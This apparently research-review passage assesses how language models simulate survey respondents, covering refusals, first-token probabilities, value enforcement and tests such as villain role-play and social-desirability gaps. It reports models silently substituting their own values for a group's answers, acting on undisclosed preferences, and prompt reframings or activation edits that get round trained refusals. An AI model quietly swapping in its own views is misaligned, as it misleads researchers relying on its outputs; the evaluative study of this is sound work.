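They interpret the results on LGBTQ+ questions mainly as suppression and those on gender questions mainly as representational bias. But models had the same accuracy, 0.58, on both topics, so only the refusal rate separates them. Poor answers and frequent refusals could just as well mean that models know little about a topic and also avoid it.

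Zahraei and colleagues drew the category boundaries themselves, so they checked them with a statistical clustering method that had no preset refusal threshold. It put all 11 suppression questions in high-refusal groups and none of the representational-bias questions there. This result supports the division by refusal rate, but they acknowledge that the division by accuracy remains their own choice. The figures are also averages over many models. One model may refuse a question that another answers accurately, so an evaluator can't use this classification to diagnose a particular model.

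### Does the higher accuracy show knowledge?

The main comparison is between different sets of questions. Models don't refuse at random, and the questions they refuse may be easier or harder to score well on for reasons unrelated to training. In the European survey analysed in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), the two questions that people most often left unanswered were about their position on the left-right scale and whether women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. At least one language model also refused each of these completely.

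Zahraei and colleagues answer this objection by comparing refusals with answers to the same question. The paired difference on sensitive questions was 0.025, with a p-value of 0.025. This comparison also uses probabilities on both sides, so it doesn't compare an average of probabilities with a written whole number. When they removed the mislabelled refusals, the difference rose to 0.030 and the p-value fell to 0.003, so the labelling errors had apparently made the measured difference smaller.

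Even when refusals and answers are paired by question, they still come from different models and countries. If better-informed models also refuse more, refusals will score higher even if no individual model has more knowledge than its answers show. Accuracy was higher behind refusals than in answers in 19 of the 26 models, which is some evidence against this explanation, but that count isn't paired by question. On the 29 sensitive questions, a comparison of whole distributions within each model found that refusals were closer to the survey in 11 of 17 models, as measured by total variation. Chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about one time in six.

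The difference is also small, at 0.025 on a four-point scale. On benign questions the paired difference was 0.012, which was not statistically significant. But by a rough calculation from the p-values, the sensitive and benign differences aren't reliably different from each other. The contrast is clearer with benign questions that AI models selected, where the difference was −0.007.

With only 29 sensitive questions, the result depends heavily on which questions were chosen. On the wider set of 222, this difference in average accuracy fell to zero. Zahraei and colleagues point out that the full distributions behind refusals remained closer to the survey, but the advantage on total variation fell from 0.045 to 0.022. Their explanation, that safety training targets only a few topics, is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. New questions on the same narrow topics would test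 it properly.

An accuracy of 0.718 doesn't by itself indicate knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues publish examples covering 11 combinations of country and question, and an even split over the answer options would average 0.79 on those. The examples aren't a random sample, and an even split would do worse on questions like the Libyan one, where almost everyone agrees. But an evaluator would need the even-split score for all 29 questions before treating 0.718 as evidence of knowledge.

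The same problem affects the distance measures. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) also points out that next-token probabilities are usually too concentrated. If the probabilities behind refusals are more evenly spread than those behind willing answers, they will be closer to most surveys even if they contain no more information about the population. Comparing the entropy of the two sets of distributions would show whether this explains the result.

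If a model has learned about a country's opinions, its answer probabilities should fit that country better than neighbouring ones. Zahraei and colleagues also tested this. For each model, they compared the probability that the distribution behind a refusal gave to the most common answer in the named country with the probability it gave to the most common answers in other countries. For most models the difference was zero or only slightly above, and they describe the country-specific signal as weak. So when a model refuses to answer as a Libyan, the probabilities behind its refusal may roughly reflect the region's opinions but contain little that is specific to Libya.

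### Can first-token probabilities be trusted?

The readout also assumes that the probabilities of the digits reflect what the model would have answered. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt this. It compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the answer in the written reply, using 414 Pew questions and six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13% for the largest. Refusals caused many of the mismatches but far from all. When the prompt included an example reply that ended in "C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, even though its written answers were more evenly distributed.

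Zahraei and colleagues found a closer match using newer models and prompts that asked for a number. In 595,865 answered cases, the most probable digit matched the written answer 92.5% of the time, and the rate was the same on sensitive questions. This answers Wang and colleagues' objection for cases where the model replies. When the model refuses, the digits may hold only a tiny share of the probability, and there is no written answer to check them against. An evaluator could come closer to such a check by choosing questions that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers, repeating them many times, and testing whether the forced-choice distribution predicts the answers it does give.

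Relabelling the options is another check. Zahraei and colleagues reversed the numbering of the answers to all 29 sensitive questions for Tulu-3-8B after preference optimization, then converted the results back to the original scale. Accuracy on a single question changed by 0.147 on average and by 0.612 at most. Replacing the numbers with letters changed it by 0.099. These shifts suggest some option-order bias and are several times as large as the paired difference of 0.025.

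They reply that the shifts went in both directions and so wouldn't systematically favour refusals, but they advise against interpreting the readout for any single question. An evaluator would most want to know what one model would have answered to one question about Libya, and the readout can't reliably show that.

When a model refuses to answer, it may have no accurate knowledge to withhold. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) argue that refusals can conceal unfair preferences that ordinary fairness tests miss. A model's harsh stereotype about a conservative country could look like accurate knowledge if people there happened to give harsh answers too.

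Zahraei and colleagues also intervened in the internal activity of two models and could make refusals appear or disappear in the generated text, which is stronger evidence that some refusals involve a removable block. Their search for a feature in Tulu-3-8B that was active mainly on sensitive questions gave a less secure result. They estimated the feature's effect in 30 runs of the analysis, and the average was statistically clear, but the effect was positive in only 16 runs. They note that the effect on benign questions was exactly zero in all 30 runs and that randomly chosen features had no effect, and they regard the feature only as a candidate. The result didn't carry over to OLMo or Llama.

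Their most cautious conclusion is that alignment both blocks answers and partly changes the knowledge behind them. In the later layers of the models they examined, differences between countries seemed to be partly reversed, which could be a sign of erasure. That analysis included no base models, so the reversal might have existed before alignment.

### Asking about an average person

An easier way to find out what answer a refusal conceals is to reword the question. With the third-person framing, the refusal rate on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. Zahraei and colleagues list cases where a model that had refused in persona then gave an answer close to the survey average. One version of OLMo-7B refused to say as a Jordanian whether university matters more for boys than for girls, but correctly gave 3 out of 4 for an average Jordanian. They chose these cases to illustrate the effect,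 so we can't tell from them how often a model that first refuses then answers correctly.

The third-person framing was also more accurate, by 0.030 on sensitive questions. On benign questions it was slightly less accurate, by 0.004. Because error is 1 minus accuracy, these figures give a double difference of 0.034. Another set of averages in the paper measures how much each framing improves on answers with no country named. The third-person framing gained 0.081 on sensitive questions and 0.115 on benign ones, while the persona framing gained 0.031 and 0.084. From those, the double difference is

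(0.081 − 0.031) − (0.115 − 0.084) = 0.019

Both results point towards value enforcement, but they are small. The larger, 0.034, is about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Neither figure counts refusals as errors, so both measure only the answers that models do give. The benign and sensitive questions also weren't matched for how much people disagree about them or how far the population is from the model's default.

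Zahraei and colleagues think the differences between models are the best evidence that the framing gets around a block. Base models gained almost nothing from it, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gained the most. But GPT-5 doesn't fit that explanation well, because it had no excess refusals on sensitive questions. Most of its improvement must have come from better answers rather than fewer refusals. Either its values had been shaping the answers it gave in persona, or it was worse at answering as a person than at estimating an average.

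The framing reproduced the average opinion better but the spread of opinions worse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence from the survey, which is 0 for identical distributions, rose from 0.435 to 0.451. The wording may make the model less likely to represent disagreement, because an average person has only one answer. The probabilities seem to have narrowed mainly on the moderate questions, which make up most of the survey; on the sensitive questions, they became slightly more spread out. Asking for the percentage of people who chose each option would avoid building an average into the question.

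Accurate answers that appear only after a change of prompt don't always indicate a trained block. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers did much better on cultural questions when the prompt stated the cultural context. The models had the knowledge but often didn't use it when the prompt's language was the only cue. This happened without refusals, so an evaluator needs to test the same change of prompt on neutral questions before attributing an improvement to a block.

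### One answer for fourteen countries

When Zahraei and colleagues asked questions in the country's main language instead of English, persona refusals on sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 16.2%. But average accuracy across all questions also fell, from 0.684 to 0.665, and models made fewer distinctions between countries.

When asked in Arabic, models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% in English. Iraq and Sudan, for example, received nearly the same answers. Some identical answers are correct, because countries that average 2.8 and 3.1 on a four-point scale both round to 3. But rounding can't explain a 20-point increase when only the language changed. Bad translation is also an unlikely cause, because bilingual reviewers rated the Arabic translations 4.29 out of 5.

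A model that refuses to answer as a Libyan in English and then answers in Arabic may therefore be giving a generic Arab answer. To check, an evaluator can ask it the same question in Arabic, but have it answer as someone from another Arabic-speaking country whose survey results differ clearly from Libya's. If the answer doesn't change, the model has stopped refusing but hasn't demonstrated any knowledge of Libya. Zahraei and colleagues add that they couldn't separate knowledge of a culture from general ability in its language.

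### Wrong answers without a refusal

The method can miss a lot of value enforcement, because Zahraei and colleagues count willing but wrong answers as representational bias even if the model was giving its own values. Most of the nine questions classified this way are about gender equality, and developers are quite likely to train models towards egalitarian answers on that topic. Some of the clearest value enforcement in the study could therefore be misclassified as representational bias.

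GPT-5's low refusal rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Zahraei and colleagues take it as evidence that alignment doesn't have to make models refuse sensitive questions, but trained values could still interfere with GPT-5's answers. The experiments in *Value Leakage* (2026) suggest that models can act on their own preferences without saying so, even in choices between leisure activities.

*The Wrong Kind of Right* (Deng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models give wrong answers on sensitive topics without refusing. The researchers built 2,032 pairs of short stories, each with a yes-or-no question. In one story, parents reject a transgender woman as a babysitter because she has been a bad influence on their children, and in the paired story they reject a man for the same reason. Asked whether the rejected person was untrustworthy with children, GPT-5.5 answered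 yes for the man and no for the transgender woman.

The story supplies the evidence, so a model can answer without knowing anything about any population. Deng and colleagues counted how often a model got the story about the less stereotyped person right but the paired story wrong. The rate ranged from 4.7% to 18.9% across 25 models, which almost never refused to answer, while people made no such errors.

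Some of these errors could come from careless reading, which would also produce errors in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 failed only on the stereotype-related story in 17.6% of the relevant pairs and made the reverse error in 6.4%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 10.7% and 3.6%. Trained caution about stereotypes is a good explanation for the results of those two models. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest rate of failing only on the stereotype-related story, 18.9%, but it made the reverse error in 25.0% of pairs, so its result is poor evidence of value enforcement. Six of the 25 models made the reverse error significantly more often than the stereotype-related one.

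The comparison with base models gave mixed results. The error rate rose with instruction training from 1.3% to 6.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.6% to 6.3% in Gemma-3-27B, but it fell from 12.3% to 5.7% in Mistral-7B. Deng and colleagues set the Mistral result aside because its base model also got most of the ordinary stories wrong.

They also looked at which answer three models favoured at each layer, or step of computation inside the model. In 50% to 97% of the failures they examined, the model favoured the correct "yes" at a middle layer and then ended with "no". None of the successful cases could show this pattern, because the researchers had chosen them for ending with "yes". Jiaqi Deng (2026) found in *Wrong Before Right* that models often lean towards a wrong answer in the middle layers and correct it later. A late change is therefore weak evidence of suppression unless it is larger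 than on comparable neutral questions. In two of the three models, Llama and Gemma, the late difference between paired stories was much larger after instruction training than before, which is better evidence that training contributed.

These stories test whether a model accepts unwelcome evidence about an individual, not whether it can represent a population. They support the general claim that training can override an answer the model has the information to give, but they don't confirm that the probabilities behind a refusal contain accurate knowledge of Libyans or Egyptians. They also show that an evaluator who relies on refusals would miss failures in some of the most capable models tested. To find those failures, the evaluator has to check whether the answers a model gives without refusing have moved towards its own default.

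## How can an evaluator detect a willing answer that follows the model's values instead of the group's?

An evaluator can spot a refusal without survey data, but a *substituted answer*, in which the model willingly gives its default position instead of the population's, looks like any other answer. If a simulated Libyan rates homosexuality 7 out of 10, only someone who knows the survey average of 1.1 will notice the mistake. Researchers often simulate a population because they don't have its answers, so the mistake can end up in their data unnoticed.

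The survey result alone can't show why a model's answer is wrong, because the error could come from the model's own position, a guess or a stereotype. A developer who trains the model to refuse less could turn refusals into answers that follow the model's values, and the falling refusal rate would look like progress. To tell the three causes apart, an evaluator needs to know the direction of the errors for several groups with different opinions.

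### Which way the error points

The evaluator first measures the model's default by asking the question without naming a population, in the same language and wording as the persona version. The evaluator then asks the model to answer as groups whose real answers lie on both sides of that default. If the model substitutes its own position, its answers will be too high for groups below the default and too low for groups above it. Training might also block only one side, such as condemnation but not approval. In that case, the error should shrink for groups above the default but not reverse.

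Missing knowledge usually produces other patterns. A model with little information about a group may spread its answers evenly, which puts their average at the middle of the scale. It may also give an average country's answer, or exaggerate whatever it associates with the group.

Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 to 10. The model's default is 7, the middle of the scale is 5.5 and the average country is at 4. In the first three rows, the model's answer falls halfway between the group's real answer and the point named. In the last row, the model exaggerates each group's distance from the average country by a quarter. The errors are in brackets.

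| What influences the answer | Group at 2 | Group at 6 | Group at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's default (7) | 4.5 (+2.5) | 6.5 (+0.5) | 7.5 (−0.5) |
| The middle of the scale (5.5) | 3.75 (+1.75) | 5.75 (−0.25) | 6.75 (−1.25) |
| The average country (4) | 3 (+1) | 5 (−1) | 6 (−2) |
| A stereotype of the group | 1.5 (−0.5) | 6.5 (+0.5) | 9 (+1) |

An evaluator can't use the group at 2 to tell the first three explanations apart, because all three make that group's answer too high. The group at 6 works for this because it lies between the default and the other two points. The evaluator can then use the group at 8 to tell substitution from stereotyping.

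With more groups, an evaluator can fit a straight line:

persona answer = a + b × real answer

If b is below 1, the model makes groups look more alike than they are, and its answers move towards the point a ÷ (1 − b). In the first row, b is 0.5 and a is 3.5, so that point is 7, the model's default. In the last row, b is 1.25, so the model exaggerates the differences between groups. If b is 1 and a isn't zero, the model shifts every group by the same amount. This calculation is a suggestion, not an established measure, and it needs a dozen or more groups to be much use.

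Even a clear pull towards the default isn't enough to diagnose value enforcement, because ignorance can cause it too. The evaluator still needs the description partner and the neutral partner.

### Where the direction can't decide

The Libyan question suits this test poorly because the real average is 1.1 and the scale stops at 1. Almost any error, including pure noise, will point towards an accepting default. When a group's real average is near the end of a scale, an evaluator can measure the size of an error but learn little about its cause.

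The test also fails when the default coincides with one of the other points. If a model's default is 5.5, substitution and an even split would produce the same errors. If its default is liberal and the group is American Democrats, a stereotype of Democrats would produce roughly the same errors as substitution. Republicans would be a better choice, because many of their real answers lie between the model's default and the stereotype of Republicans.

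A model may answer near the middle of the scale because it knows little about the group or because it is avoiding a position. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) asked three small open models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. About 40% of Qwen's answers were in a narrow range around 5 and 6 out of 10, which could have either cause. Neutral questions help distinguish the two, because a model that avoids taking a position should choose the middle mainly on charged topics, while a model that knows little about Vietnam should also choose it on neutral ones.

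Dang and colleagues removed the middle option by turning each survey question into a dilemma with two choices. For example, they asked whether an employee would support replacing religious holidays with elective ones, instead of asking how important religion is. All three models then leaned further towards secular and individualist values than they had on the survey, so some of their neutral answers may have concealed a position. But a dilemma about holidays differs from a question about the importance of religion. When Dang and colleagues gave both versions to 65 Vietnamese people, the survey answers significantly predicted the choices on only six of ten topics.

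### When personas move away from the default

In some studies the errors point away from the model's default. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 questions about abortion and unauthorized immigration from the 2020 American National Election Studies. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions people adopt without thinking.) The models answered as members of 395 groups, each defined by a combination of sex, race, education and religion.

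When GPT-4 had no persona, its main answer on abortion was that a woman should always be able to obtain one as a matter of personal choice. About half of the survey's respondents agreed. The answer stayed the same when Li and colleagues gave it personas that specified sex, race and education. When they added religion, the main answer across all the personas became that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, an answer that about 23% of respondents had chosen. The largest Llama model changed in the same way.

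The religious personas made the overall result on abortion much more restrictive than the survey's, which looks like a stereotype of religious Americans. If training had enforced a permissive position, their answers should have been closer to that position than real believers' answers are. The result also shows that GPT-4 would give a conservative answer on one of the most contested topics in American politics.

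On immigration, nearly every persona answered that unauthorized immigrants should be able to stay and eventually become citizens if they meet certain requirements. In the survey, 54.8% of respondents chose that option. It was also GPT-4's main answer without a persona, so an evaluator can't tell from the direction of the error whether the model was giving its own position or the most common American one.

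Li and colleagues also counted the subgroups in which more than 95% of the answers were the same. On immigration, this was true of about 30% of subgroups in the survey and nearly all of them in GPT-4's answers. On abortion, the shares were 40% and 80%. The real gap is probably larger, because the survey figures overstate how united people are. The survey's 6,475 respondents were spread over 395 subgroups, an average of 16 in each, and a subgroup with only one respondent automatically counts as unanimous.

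Li and colleagues explain this uniformity with the *accuracy-optimization hypothesis*, which says that training for accuracy leads a model to give each group's most common answer every time, as in the earlier example where 60% of people agreed with a statement. This explanation doesn't involve values. On immigration, always giving the most common answer would match 59% of respondents, and GPT-4 matched 55%. On abortion, it would match 56%, and GPT-4 matched 49%. The hypothesis can also explain the change on abortion if GPT-4 overestimates how many religious Americans favour restrictions.

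Li and colleagues mention that developers' guardrails could also distort simulated opinions, but they couldn't measure this because they had only two political questions and no base models.

Models also tend to give a group's typical answer when they answer as a specific individual. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for someone with the same profile, but only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. The profile also explained far more variation in the models' answers than in people's. Measured against the variation in human answers, it explained 0.617 for Gemini, 0.468 for GPT-5-mini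 and 0.192 for humans.

Suchecki and Florès separate two errors that an overall accuracy score would combine. A model can exaggerate or mute the differences between personas, which changes the slope b in the straight-line calculation. It can also shift all personas in one direction, which changes the intercept a. The shared shift is more likely to come from value training, provided that it is larger on charged topics than on neutral ones.

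A few results from the earlier sections also fit stereotyping better than substitution. GPT-4o's simulated Finn, for instance, would have been nearly perfect if the model had given its default answers. On the six questions for which the table above gives the default, the Korean personas of Jang and colleagues erred towards the default on three (penalties, economic support, and work and family) and away from it on the other three (climate strategy, climate technology and housing). An evaluator who had asked only the first three could have concluded that GPT-6-sol was imposing its own politics on Koreans.

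### Social desirability in simulated surveys

People often give interviewers the answer that sounds most acceptable, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, looked for a similar bias in simulated Americans and measured its direction. They gave each of three models 5,441 personas with randomly combined attributes, such as age, race, party and church attendance, and asked ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies.

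For nine of the questions, they labelled one end of the options as socially desirable. On health insurance, for example, it was an increase in government spending to help people pay. They then calculated a *signed desirability gap*:

gap = (model's average desirability − people's average desirability) ÷ length of the scale

For questions whose options have no order, the gap is the share of personas that chose the desirable option minus the share of real respondents who did. GPT-4.1-mini had a gap of +0.198 on health insurance, which means its personas chose higher spending about 20 percentage points more often than real respondents did.

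All three models leaned towards the desirable answers, with an average gap of +0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, +0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini and +0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B. The average for Llama-3.1-70B understates its errors because positive and negative gaps partly cancel out. On gay marriage, for example, its personas gave the desirable answer less often than real respondents (−0.169). Chapala and colleagues therefore also report the average size of the gap regardless of its sign, which was 0.178 for that model.

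The most useful result for the direction test is that GPT-4.1-mini had a positive gap on race diversity, refugees and income inequality in every subgroup examined, including those defined by ideology and party. If the model had pulled everyone towards the average American, its simulated liberals should have leaned less towards the desirable answers than real liberals. If it had only exaggerated political differences, its simulated conservatives should have leaned less towards those answers than real conservatives. Instead, both groups shifted towards the desirable answers, which is closer to what value training would produce.

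The result for conservatives is less secure than the one for liberals. Chapala and colleagues drew each attribute independently, so their simulated conservatives included the same share of Democrats as the whole sample. That alone would make them lean more towards the desirable answers than real conservatives do. It would make simulated liberals lean less towards those answers than real liberals do, but they still had a positive gap.

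Another difficulty is that the desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so a model with left-wing opinions and a model that avoids giving offence would have similar gaps. Two of the questions provide a cleaner test because left-wing and right-wing respondents differed only slightly on them, but GPT-4.1-mini's results were inconsistent, with a gap of +0.301 on drug addiction and −0.048 on gender roles.

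Chapala and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt. The first put the question in the third person ("How would this respondent assess…") and, on four questions, also made the wording more neutral. The second reversed the question, so agreement became disagreement. The third told the model to value logic and evidence, and the fourth promised that nobody would judge the answers. The table shows how each changed the average size of the gap.

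| Change to the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gap | 0.314 | 0.178 | 0.198 |
| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065 | +0.043 | −0.050 |
| Reversed question (six questions only) | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Appeal to logic | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042 |
| Promise of no judgment | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065 |

The third-person wording reduced the gap by about a fifth for Llama-3.1-8B and a quarter for GPT-4.1-mini, and it helped most on sensitive questions. On race diversity, GPT-4.1-mini's gap fell by 0.158, from a very high 0.429. But with only nine questions, most of the average changes could be chance. The reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was reliable across questions, as were the increases in GPT-4.1-mini's gap after the appeal to logic and the promise of no judgment. When Chapala and colleagues changed only the grammatical person, the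 gap fell reliably for both models.

Researchers routinely promise human respondents that they won't be judged, but the same promise made GPT-4.1-mini perform worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that the promise may draw attention to the possibility of judgment, but they didn't test this.

Third-person wording improved the answers, but that doesn't prove it got around a trained block. Asking "How would this respondent assess…" is close to asking for a forecast, and models often forecast better than they impersonate, even on neutral topics. Only one of the study's ten questions, about the state of the economy, had no desirable answer, so the study can't show whether third-person wording helps more where values are at stake.

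The study also did not complete the second half of the direction test. Chapala and colleagues repeated the experiment with Dutch, German and British personas, but left for future work populations whose majorities hold the opposite views. If value training causes the gap, we should see a larger positive gap in a country where most people reject the desirable answer, and almost no gap where nearly everyone already gives it.

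Asking a model to consider more viewpoints doesn't seem to remove its lean either. *CLAIMSIM*, a method in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025), makes a model generate a range of claims about an issue before it answers as a particular user. The answers became more varied but mostly stayed within the same category of opinion. The paper suggests that changing the model's stance may take further training. Enforced values could explain why the stance persists, but so could a fixed stereotype of the user.

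### Can models play villains?

In fiction, the prompt can supply everything a model needs to know about a character, so ignorance is a less likely reason for a poor portrayal. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, used this to test whether safety training keeps models from playing bad people. They chose 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a profile and a scene to continue. Other language models then looked for places where the portrayal contradicted the character's traits and deducted 1 to 5 points for each:

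score = 5 − 0.5 × (all deductions) − 0.1 × (largest deduction) + 0.15 × (number of turns the character speaks)

| Moral level | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | | 3.14 |
| Egoists | | 2.71 |
| Villains | Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

The largest drop, 0.43, came between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but don't set out to harm anyone. Neither describing the role in the third person nor letting the model reason first changed the pattern.

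Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. Yi and colleagues list hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52) as the hardest traits for villains. They argue that these traits conflict most directly with training to be honest and helpful.

Their own figures don't fit that argument very well. Loyal villains had a penalty of 3.74, higher than any trait on their list, although there were only 23 loyal villains. Even among moral paragons, loyalty had a penalty of 3.43, more than cruelty had among villains (3.33). Developers don't train models to avoid loyalty. It may be hard to portray because it depends on relationships that a short scene doesn't explain.

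Yi and colleagues also argue that the cause isn't a lack of ability. They compared their ranking of how well models play villains with Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. GLM-4.6 ranked first at playing villains but tenth on Arena, while the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 ranked 14th at playing villains but shared first place on Arena. Across the 18 models in their ranking, the correlation between the two scores works out to about 0.04, so a model's popularity on Arena says almost nothing about how well it plays a villain.

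But Arena users mostly judge how well models help with ordinary requests, and a model could be excellent at that and poor at playing any character. The argument would be much stronger if Arena scores predicted how well models play heroes but not how well they play villains. Most of the 18 models also have similar Arena scores, which makes any correlation harder to find.

Comparing heroes and villains played by the same model is better evidence, since the heroes serve as the neutral partner. This comparison supports the view that models have specific difficulty with selfish and malicious characters, but it doesn't support Yi and colleagues' claim that the most safety-trained models, such as the Claude models, suffer most. Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.45 points between flawed but good characters and egoists, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 0.48, both close to the average of 0.43. Grok 4 lost 0.56 and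 Qwen3-Max lost 0.65.

The scoring could also have contributed to the difference. Language models judged the portrayals, and their training may affect how they expect a villain to behave. A character who speaks three fewer turns also loses 0.45 points, as much as the drop from flawed but good characters to egoists, unless the shorter part contains fewer errors.

The direction of the errors is ambiguous too. In one scene, two scheming rulers should have tested each other with charm and deception, but the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and threats. A model that replaced the rulers' manners with an assistant's would have made them kinder. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceptive language more heavily than aggression. But a crude stereotype of villains would produce the same insults and threats, and would also explain why the violent, impulsive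 Begbie from *Trainspotting* was among the easiest villains to play.

These results are weak evidence about real populations. A character is one person with a written profile, so a model can play Joffrey without knowing how opinion divides in a group or reproducing that division. Also, most people who hold views a developer dislikes aren't villains. A Libyan who tells an interviewer that homosexuality is never justifiable is answering honestly, and training against deceit gives a model no reason to change that answer. The study makes it more plausible that training can leave a model worse at playing some roles even when the prompt asks for them, but it can't show how often this happens in simulated surveys.

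### Mistaking caution for politics

Errors that all point the same way can still be unrelated to the value an evaluator has in mind. For example, *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* gave models the official information on 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked them to vote. It did not tell them to answer as Swiss citizens, so the study measures the models' default votes rather than their answers in a persona.

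Grok 4.20 voted No on 91% of the 23 referendums where Yes was the progressive vote, and on 94% of another 17 where Yes was the conservative vote. Taken alone, the first result would make Grok look conservative and the second would make it look progressive. Mistral Large voted No on 78% and 88%, respectively. Neither model's rate differed significantly between the two types of proposal. The paper attributes this to both models being averse to change.

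A habit of answering No would produce the same votes as an aversion to change, because a No in these referendums generally meant keeping things as they were. Asking whether the current law should stay in place would help tell the two apart, because a model averse to change would then say Yes. Mistral's votes also depended on the language. It voted Yes on 17% of the proposals in German but on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. The Romansh figure rests on only about 28 answers, because the model refused the rest.

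Evaluators can easily make the same mistake with simulated populations. If agreement is the conservative answer to every charged question, a model that tends to disagree will make each group look too progressive, as if the model had a progressive default. An evaluator can avoid this by wording half of the questions so that agreement is the progressive answer. Errors that lean towards disagreement under both wordings come from a habit of answering, while errors that lean towards the progressive position under both make values a more likely cause.

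The study also shows that a model can have different defaults on similar topics. On 75 general policy questions, the eight models that voted in the referendums agreed most with left-wing parties. In the referendums, most agreed more with centre and centre-right parties, and a model's position on the general questions didn't predict its votes. The paper suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but reject specific proposals once the costs are clear. An evaluator could therefore get the direction of the error wrong if they take a model's default from a political questionnaire and compare it with persona answers about a specific law.

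## When does a wrong answer show missing knowledge?

An evaluator needs separate evidence to diagnose a capability failure. Errors that don't lean towards the model's default aren't enough to show that the model knows too little about the group. Badly designed tests also produce errors with no consistent direction, as do surveys that no longer describe the people they sampled.

### Signs that the knowledge is missing

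*Errors on neutral as well as charged topics* are one sign of missing knowledge. Value training should not distort a model's estimate of how many Libyans trust their banks. If the model gets both that and the question on homosexuality wrong, missing knowledge explains both errors. The evaluator should look for these errors in the model's descriptions of the population rather than in its persona answers, because a simulation failure can also make persona answers wrong on every topic.

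*Poor descriptions* count as evidence of missing knowledge because the model can describe a group without playing a member of it. But an even split across the answers is an easy baseline to beat. A model could often beat it by giving every country the world's average answer, without knowing anything about Libya in particular. A description shows knowledge of a group only if it is also more accurate than the average of other groups' answers.

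Near-identical answers for groups that really differ suggest that a model is using one description for all of them. But value enforcement can also make answers on a charged topic more alike, and in tests by Zahraei and colleagues, switching the prompt to Arabic made answers for different countries more alike. The comparison is therefore most informative when the descriptions cover neutral topics and are all in one language.

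*Improvement when the prompt supplies facts about the group* is more direct evidence. Suppose the evaluator tells the model how religious Libyans are and what they think of divorce, and its estimate of their average answer on homosexuality improves from 5 to 2. The model could work out the answer once it had these facts, so it probably lacked them before. As a control, the evaluator can instead supply the same number of irrelevant facts, such as Libya's climate and exports. If those help equally, the longer prompt caused the improvement.

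The improvement means much less if the supplied facts contain the answer. A model that reads "at least 85% of Libyans chose 1" can copy the figure, as it could for an invented country. Copying might also get around a trained block, because the model only has to repeat someone else's number. The evaluator therefore can't use success to tell ignorance from value enforcement. Failure is more informative, because a model that still answers wrongly when the prompt contains the answer doesn't lack the knowledge. This happened with Meister and colleagues' biased coin and with the personas whose attitudes Lyman and colleagues spelled out.

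### Four models against a lookup table

A simple statistical method gives a better estimate of how much a model should get right. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) used ten questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They gave four models a real respondent's profile, including age, sex, education and either political views or country, and asked how that person had answered.

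They mainly compared the models with a lookup table built from half of the respondents. The table returns the most common answer among people with the same profile, or with a broader profile where too few people match. They tested the table and the models on the other half. The figures below are the percentages of exact matches when the models gave a single answer.

| Predictor | American attitudes | World values |
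|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9 | 38.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 | 17.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9 | 24.9 |

No model beat the table in either survey, and on world values all four scored far below it. Many of the world values questions, such as those on corruption, science and dodging fares on public transport, are unlikely targets for safety training, so the errors look more like missing knowledge than value enforcement.

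Counting only exact matches exaggerates the problem, though, because most of the world values questions use scales from 1 to 10, and an answer of 9 for someone who said 10 counts as wrong. On average, Sonnet's answers to these questions missed by 1.84 points and the table's by 1.74. The table also has thousands of real answers to the question it is predicting. A model that does worse than the table has less information than the survey, but it may still have a good deal.

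The models' predictions were much more accurate when Chen and colleagues asked for the probability of each answer. On the American questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pooled predictions and the survey fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. On the world values questions, it fell from above 0.23 to below 0.05 for three models, while the smallest Llama returned unusable output 85% of the time. The models evidently contained fairly accurate information about how answers were distributed across the whole population.

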